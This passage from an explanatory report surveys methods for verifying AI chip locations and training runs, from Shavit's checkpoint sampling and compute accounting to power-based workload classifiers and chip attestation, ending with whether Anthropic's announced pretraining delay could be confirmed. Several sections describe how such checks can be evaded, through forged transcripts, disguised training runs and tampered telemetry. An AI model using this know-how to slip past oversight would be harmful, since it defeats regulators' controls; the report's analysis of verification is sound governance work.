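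Nvidia will also voluntarily require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that it was introducing a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to detect smuggling, as TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Under a voluntary scheme, the seller decides which customers to check and what to tell the government, so after the 50,000-chip error, officials have good reason to want the results of those checks directly.

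The privacy objection is that chip owners would reveal the locations of sensitive data centres. But a timing check can be made coarse, since an export official needs to know only which country a chip is in. Cost is a less serious concern. The scheme needs trusted servers in many regions and some new software, but the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and the largest buyers order them by the thousand.

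The two sides disagree more sharply about security. Nvidia argued in 2025 that back doors and remote off-switches in chips would be a gift to hackers, and China's internet regulator summoned the company that summer over suspected tracking features. Supporters reply, correctly, that a chip can be designed to answer a timing test without giving anyone control of it. But any added remote function gives attackers more code to target, and foreign buyers may not believe the assurances. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also answer the test from another computer near the testing server. Ansari's standard for governance hardware is that tampering should leave evidence, since no chip can be made tamper-proof.

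Location checks would have helped only partly with Megaspeed, because a chip in a box has no power and cannot respond to a check. Officials would have had a list of chips that did not respond, some in Malaysian warehouses and some perhaps elsewhere. They would still have had to send someone to look for the chips, but they would have known how many to look for.

### Counting from outside

Researchers without access to invoices can estimate the total number of AI chips from published sales. Epoch AI divides each chip company's revenue by estimated prices and compares the result with what companies and analysts say about production. In January 2026 it put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI gives ranges for its estimates because they are sensitive to price. For example, $10 billion of sales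 is about 222,000 chips at the $45,000 implied by Megaspeed's imports, and about 278,000 at $36,000.

For individual sites, the group combines building permits, company statements and satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts identify the cooling equipment in the images, estimate how much heat it can remove and use that to estimate how much electricity the chips inside use. The first version of this data, released in November 2025, covered 13 large American sites that together had about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. The estimates can be wrong because cooling units of similar size can differ greatly in capacity, and a building may have them long before it has chips.

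Colossus 1, the data centre whose capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX, offers a rough check on estimates of chip numbers based on power use. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the site needed about 300 megawatts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 300 megawatts would run about 214,000 chips, close to the 220,000 or more reported for the site. At 2 kilowatts, a reasonable figure for newer chips, the estimate would be 150,000. An analyst who does not know the type of chip can therefore be wrong by about a third even with the right figure for power.

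### Energy surveys

Official energy surveys cover more buildings in less detail. In a 2024 report to Congress, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, and projected a share of between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The laboratory based these figures largely on equipment shipments and assumptions about use rather than meter readings at each site, and they include email, banking and video as well as AI.

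In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but dropped the emergency survey after the industry sued. The European Union has had more success with compulsory reporting. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use every year to a European database, though the public sees only combined figures. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, which could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, would need around 7 megawatts. The database should therefore include almost any European site where a company could train a model above that threshold, although it was not designed to identify such sites.

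Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use. The two figures are more useful together than alone. If a site imported 20,000 chips but draws only enough power for 5,000, an inspector can ask whether the rest are idle or have been moved.

Like company accounts, records of chip sales, cloud use and data centres are most useful for setting an upper limit on what a company could have done. A company with access to only 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so an overseer looking for runs of that size can ignore it. With 100,000 H100s, the same run takes about a month, but the records show only that the company could have done it, since the chips could equally have been used to run existing models for customers. Ansari notes that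 power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an error rate for attempts to detect training this way.

Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed show the limits of tracking compute through contracts. Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed's contracts list the number of systems, the price and the Alibaba subsidiary that paid. An investigator would need the machines' logs to find out whether those systems trained a model and how large it was.

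## Technical checks on declared training runs

Machine logs are the most direct record of a training run, but the developer keeps them, could alter them and treats much of their content as secret. So researchers have looked for ways to test a developer's declaration without seeing its model or data. Inspectors could already count chips and interview staff. More powerful methods, which re-run samples of the work or rely on chips that report their own activity, still have unsolved problems. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and technical checks could confirm only part of this.

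### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Much of this research builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after an earlier language model. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to confirm that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips to break an agreed rule on training, even if the chips' owner was a hostile state. The rule might limit total compute, or the share of training that used reinforcement learning. The check would work as follows:

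1. At random moments, about once every ten days, built-in software briefly pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's parameters in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The chip stores only a hash, a short code computed from the copy. Nobody can work out the parameters from the hash, but changing any of them would change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model saved along the way, known as checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of these files rather than the files themselves.
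3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads their hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The two sides re-run short segments of the training on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. Starting from one checkpoint and the recorded data, they should arrive at the next.

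The re-run checkpoint W′ only approximately matches the recorded checkpoint W, because tiny hardware differences build up during training. The test is whether the distance between them, ‖W − W′‖, is below a small limit. The inspector learns whether the test succeeded but never sees the parameters or the data.

Sampling works because a large run occupies many chips. If a run used a tenth of an owner's chips, a random sample of 22 would include at least one chip from the run about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Shavit calculated that an inspector would need to check about 60 chips a year at an owner with 100,000 H100s to enforce a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 770 for a limit of roughly 10^25. Those samples give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of twice the limit, because an inspector cannot tell from a hash taken early in a run whether the run later exceeded the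 limit.

To police training runs of 10^25 FLOP across ten million faster chips worldwide, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit's design had known gaps. The most serious was that nobody could reliably tell a genuine training transcript from a carefully forged one, and other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test. Requiring developers to file a hash of their data before training would make forgery harder. But in reinforcement learning, much of the data is generated during the run, so developers can't file a hash of the full dataset in advance. This limitation matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

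The same chips can run climate models and other scientific work, which would leave no model parameters to record. Shavit expected some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably tell such work from training. The guarantee would cover only chips the owner let inspectors monitor.

### The methods under study

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector must check both that declared uses of computing are what the developer says they are and that there are no large undeclared uses. Based on interviews with 18 experts, the paper concludes that governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to do both. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

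The main technical methods need different kinds of access and give different kinds of proof.

| Method | What it can show | Access needed | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Too few chip-hours remain for a large run | Chip counts and a register of jobs | How the site divides its computing | Counting is possible now; confirming the jobs is harder |
| Partial re-running | Sampled jobs ran as declared | Code, data and checkpoints, inside a trusted cluster | Only the result, if the cluster is secure | Research stage |
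| Connection limits | Groups of chips could not efficiently train a large model together | Cables and network equipment | The network's layout | Probably feasible soon with outside equipment |
| Workload classification | A chip is probably training a model | Readings of power, memory and similar measures | The type of work and its timing | Usable by cloud providers; unreliable if the operator can alter the readings |
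| Self-reporting hardware | Agreed facts about a job, such as its total FLOP | New chips, or devices attached to old ones | Only the agreed facts | Parts exist; strong versions are years away |

Most of this work assumes that rival states are checking each other and would attack the equipment. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can demand records and punish a company that refuses. Ansari suggests that modest tools, such as the counters already built into chips, may be enough for domestic rules where operators cooperate.

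### Compute accounting

An inspector can check for a forbidden training run without knowing what every chip did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one method, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and the inspector confirms as many as possible. The inspector then works out whether the remaining chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden run.

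Consider a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent utilisation. In 90 days it can perform:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The operator declares that it trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP. The inspector confirms that 80 per cent of the chip-hours went to other work, such as answering customers' questions. The other 20 per cent could have performed about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could not have completed a 10^26 FLOP run on its own in that period.

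That conclusion depends on every figure in the calculation.

| Assumption changed | Unconfirmed compute (FLOP) | Below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Utilisation of 50 per cent | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Utilisation of 65 per cent | 1.01 × 10^26 | No |
| Only 70 per cent confirmed | 9.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Only 65 per cent confirmed | 1.09 × 10^26 | No |
| Utilisation of 50 per cent and 70 per cent confirmed | 1.17 × 10^26 | No |
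| Peak speed doubled by using 8-bit numbers | 1.24 × 10^26 | No |
| Another site with 15,000 unmonitored chips | 1.09 × 10^26 | No |
| A period of 180 days | 1.24 × 10^26 | No |

The conclusion in the example would hold despite one moderate error, but not two at once. The inspector should use the highest utilisation and speed that the unconfirmed chips could have reached, because the site's average may be much lower. Baker and colleagues list estimating that maximum for a given type of job as an open research problem. The 8-bit case is the most troubling because one ordinary engineering choice doubles the result.

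A lower threshold makes the task much harder. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP (the threshold the EU uses and Anthropic recommends), the inspector would have to confirm about 97 per cent of the site's chip-hours. A small error in classifying routine work could then hide the whole run.

The inspector also needs a complete list of the developer's sites and rented capacity. Chip-location checks and outside estimates can help with this, but methods based on finding large clusters are less effective when training is spread over many sites. The accounting must also cover a long enough period, since a run could start before the 90 days or continue after them.

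Power meters offer a partial check on the register. If the declared jobs should have drawn 100 megawatts and the meters recorded 130, the inspector has a reason to ask about the difference. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, operators could fit existing machines with meters that detect tampering and send signed readings. These meters can confirm how much energy the chips used, but not what they were computing.

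### Re-running a sample

The inspector can check the 80 per cent figure by picking jobs from the register at random and repeating parts of them. The operator loads the code, model and data onto a trusted cluster, which runs a segment and compares the result with the record. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, re-running a random sample of 59 would expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry, which nobody has yet shown.

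For training jobs, the comparison uses checkpoints, as in Shavit's design. For jobs that answer customers' questions, the cluster can rerun a sample of old questions and compare the new answers with the originals. Small hardware differences can change a model's wording, so researchers are working on making answers repeatable. The inspector must then estimate how many chip-hours each job should have taken, because the register may misstate the size of a genuine job.

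Of these methods, only re-running could confirm the declared size of a particular run using existing chips. A verified transcript contains the number of parameters and training tokens, so software on the trusted cluster could calculate the training compute and give the inspector only the total.

The main obstacle is getting both sides to trust the cluster. The developer must believe that it will not leak a model worth billions of dollars, and the inspector must believe that nobody has tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult between rival governments. A company and its regulator might establish that trust sooner, perhaps by having an independent verifier run a sealed cluster on the developer's premises.

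The checks also burden developers, who must keep many checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes of storage, until an inspection. Shavit thought developers would accept checks that added 1 per cent to their training compute much more readily than checks that added 20 per cent.

### Limits on connections between chips

Some sites could show that they are unsuited to large training runs, which would leave fewer jobs to check. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange updates to its parameters, but chips that run a trained model for customers can work in smaller groups and send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else.

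Training generates far more network traffic than sending text. One set of updates for a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is a terabyte. Sending it over a link that carries one gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes, and training requires a huge number of these exchanges. Sending a million tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token, would use less than half of one per cent of the same link's capacity.

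An inspector would need to examine and monitor the cables and network equipment, but would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful and rates limits built into the chips as speculative, although limits on external equipment seem closer to use. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

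Connection limits suit a data centre that only serves customers, since a developer would be unlikely to accept them on its main training cluster. Even a restricted site could generate synthetic data for a model being trained elsewhere. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate that data towards the model's training compute, so an inspector could not assume that the site contributes none.

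### Recognising training from chip readings

Training a model and running it for customers put different physical demands on a chip. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model. Software can learn to distinguish the two by their patterns of power and memory use, without access to the model or its data.

When Ansari reviewed this field in April 2026, one classifier had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions. But nobody had systematically tested a classifier against operators who tried to disguise their work. There was also no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection, so a regulator could not know how many sites it would wrongly flag.

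In June, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) supplied some of the missing figures. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 tests on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the H200 and B200. The tests comprised 867 training runs, 352 runs of already trained models and 185 other jobs, including scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs.

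The software recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then classified each half-minute sample as training or not. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, missing about 1.1 per cent of the training samples and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the others.

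A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is high for a large site. If none of a site's 100,000 chips were training, the program would still flag about 3,060 of them in any half-minute. If 1,000 were training, it would correctly flag about 989 and wrongly flag about 3,030 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. Watching for longer would help if the errors were random, but a legitimate job that resembles training might trigger an alarm every time.

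When Rahman and Tajdari trained the program on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99 per cent whichever model they left out. It was less accurate on unfamiliar disguises, averaging 95.2 per cent on a type left out of its training and scoring between 43 and 87 per cent on disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the program.

Every multi-chip test scored at least 99.6 per cent, which is encouraging because frontier training uses many chips. But the largest machine had only eight chips, and the experiments took about 117 chip-hours in total. The results may not carry over to a cluster of 100,000 chips running a mixture of jobs for months.

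The method also relies on readings that nobody has tampered with. A cloud provider can use it on a customer today, because the customer doesn't control the provider's monitoring software. A developer with its own data centre controls all the hardware and software, so an inspector would need hardware that protects the readings, signs them and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Even reliable readings would show only that chips were training, not whether they were training one 10^26 FLOP model or a hundred small ones.

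### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware could make such records much harder to fake. Nvidia's H100 chip already has a secret key fused into it during manufacturing. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, and it can then sign a statement about what it is running. An inspector who trusts the chip can verify the signed statement remotely. This process, called attestation, could in principle confirm that a job stayed below a compute limit without exposing the model.

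Existing chip security features are not strong enough for frontier training. Ansari reported in April that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though the company had suggested that its next generation would support them. The H100 also has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find software faults, not to stop an owner from changing the count. Researchers also repeatedly found ways around the security of Intel's SGX processors.

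A stronger design adds a separate processor in a sealed case. The processor monitors the data going into and out of the AI chip, keeps a signed record, and destroys its secret keys if someone opens the case. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. For counters built into new chips, Ansari cites longer estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them.

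The UN Scientific Advisory Board found even less agreement about hardware that could satisfy rival states. Its experts' views ranged from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it was impossible. The optimists may be right about a prototype, but inspectors could rely on it only after skilled attackers had tried and failed to break it.

Baker and colleagues also discuss network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the declared job. Operators could add taps to older machines, but the taps would handle some of the developer's most sensitive information, so both sides would have to examine the design and make sure it could not send that information elsewhere.

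Owners have another reason to resist secure hardware because some designs could switch chips off as well as report on them. Whoever held the keys could shut down a competitor's or another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A regulator that wants only a count of operations could avoid much of this dispute by choosing hardware with no off-switch.

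### Could anyone confirm Anthropic's delay?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. The company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues.

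Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The objection is fair, and chip readings could not fully answer it, because they cannot show what a company had planned. To learn that, an outsider would need dated schedules, computing bookings, and interviews with the engineers who were preparing the run.

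Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is good evidence of a delay, but it does not establish the November date or show that Anthropic kept to the new schedule.

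To confirm that no pretraining took place, an inspector would have to account for chips across several sites and suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, in addition to its contracts with SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The amount of computing also makes checking difficult. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 680,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. At 35 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. An inspector would have to confirm about 88 per cent of that computing to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, and nearly 99 per cent to rule out one of 10^25 FLOP. The chip count is a rough estimate, and the actual number has probably grown since.

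Workload classification alone would not help much, because it would detect the training that Anthropic openly continued for research. The inspector would also need an agreed size limit for "smaller-scale" work and a way to distinguish a new model from further training of an old one. Re-running the opening steps of sampled jobs could show which is which, since a new model normally starts with random parameters and an existing one does not.

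Anthropic could also make the January start easier to check. Shavit proposed that developers generate a model's first parameters from a short number called a seed, so that an inspector can reproduce them. If Anthropic based the seed on a random number that a public body published in January, a verified transcript would show that this run began after the number's publication, but it would not rule out other runs.

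Interviews with staff would provide the quickest evidence. Anthropic earlier let the evaluation group METR review internal data and interview staff for a study of how fast its models were improving. A similar team could test the delay without new hardware if it had job records from every supplier and could freely choose whom to interview. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

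The best witnesses would be the engineers who run pretraining and the staff who assign chips to jobs. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, including some from its pretraining team, into safety and related work, and they may know the original schedule. The company has also begun to confine its most sensitive models to clusters that few employees can access. This protects the models from theft but leaves fewer people who would notice a hidden run.
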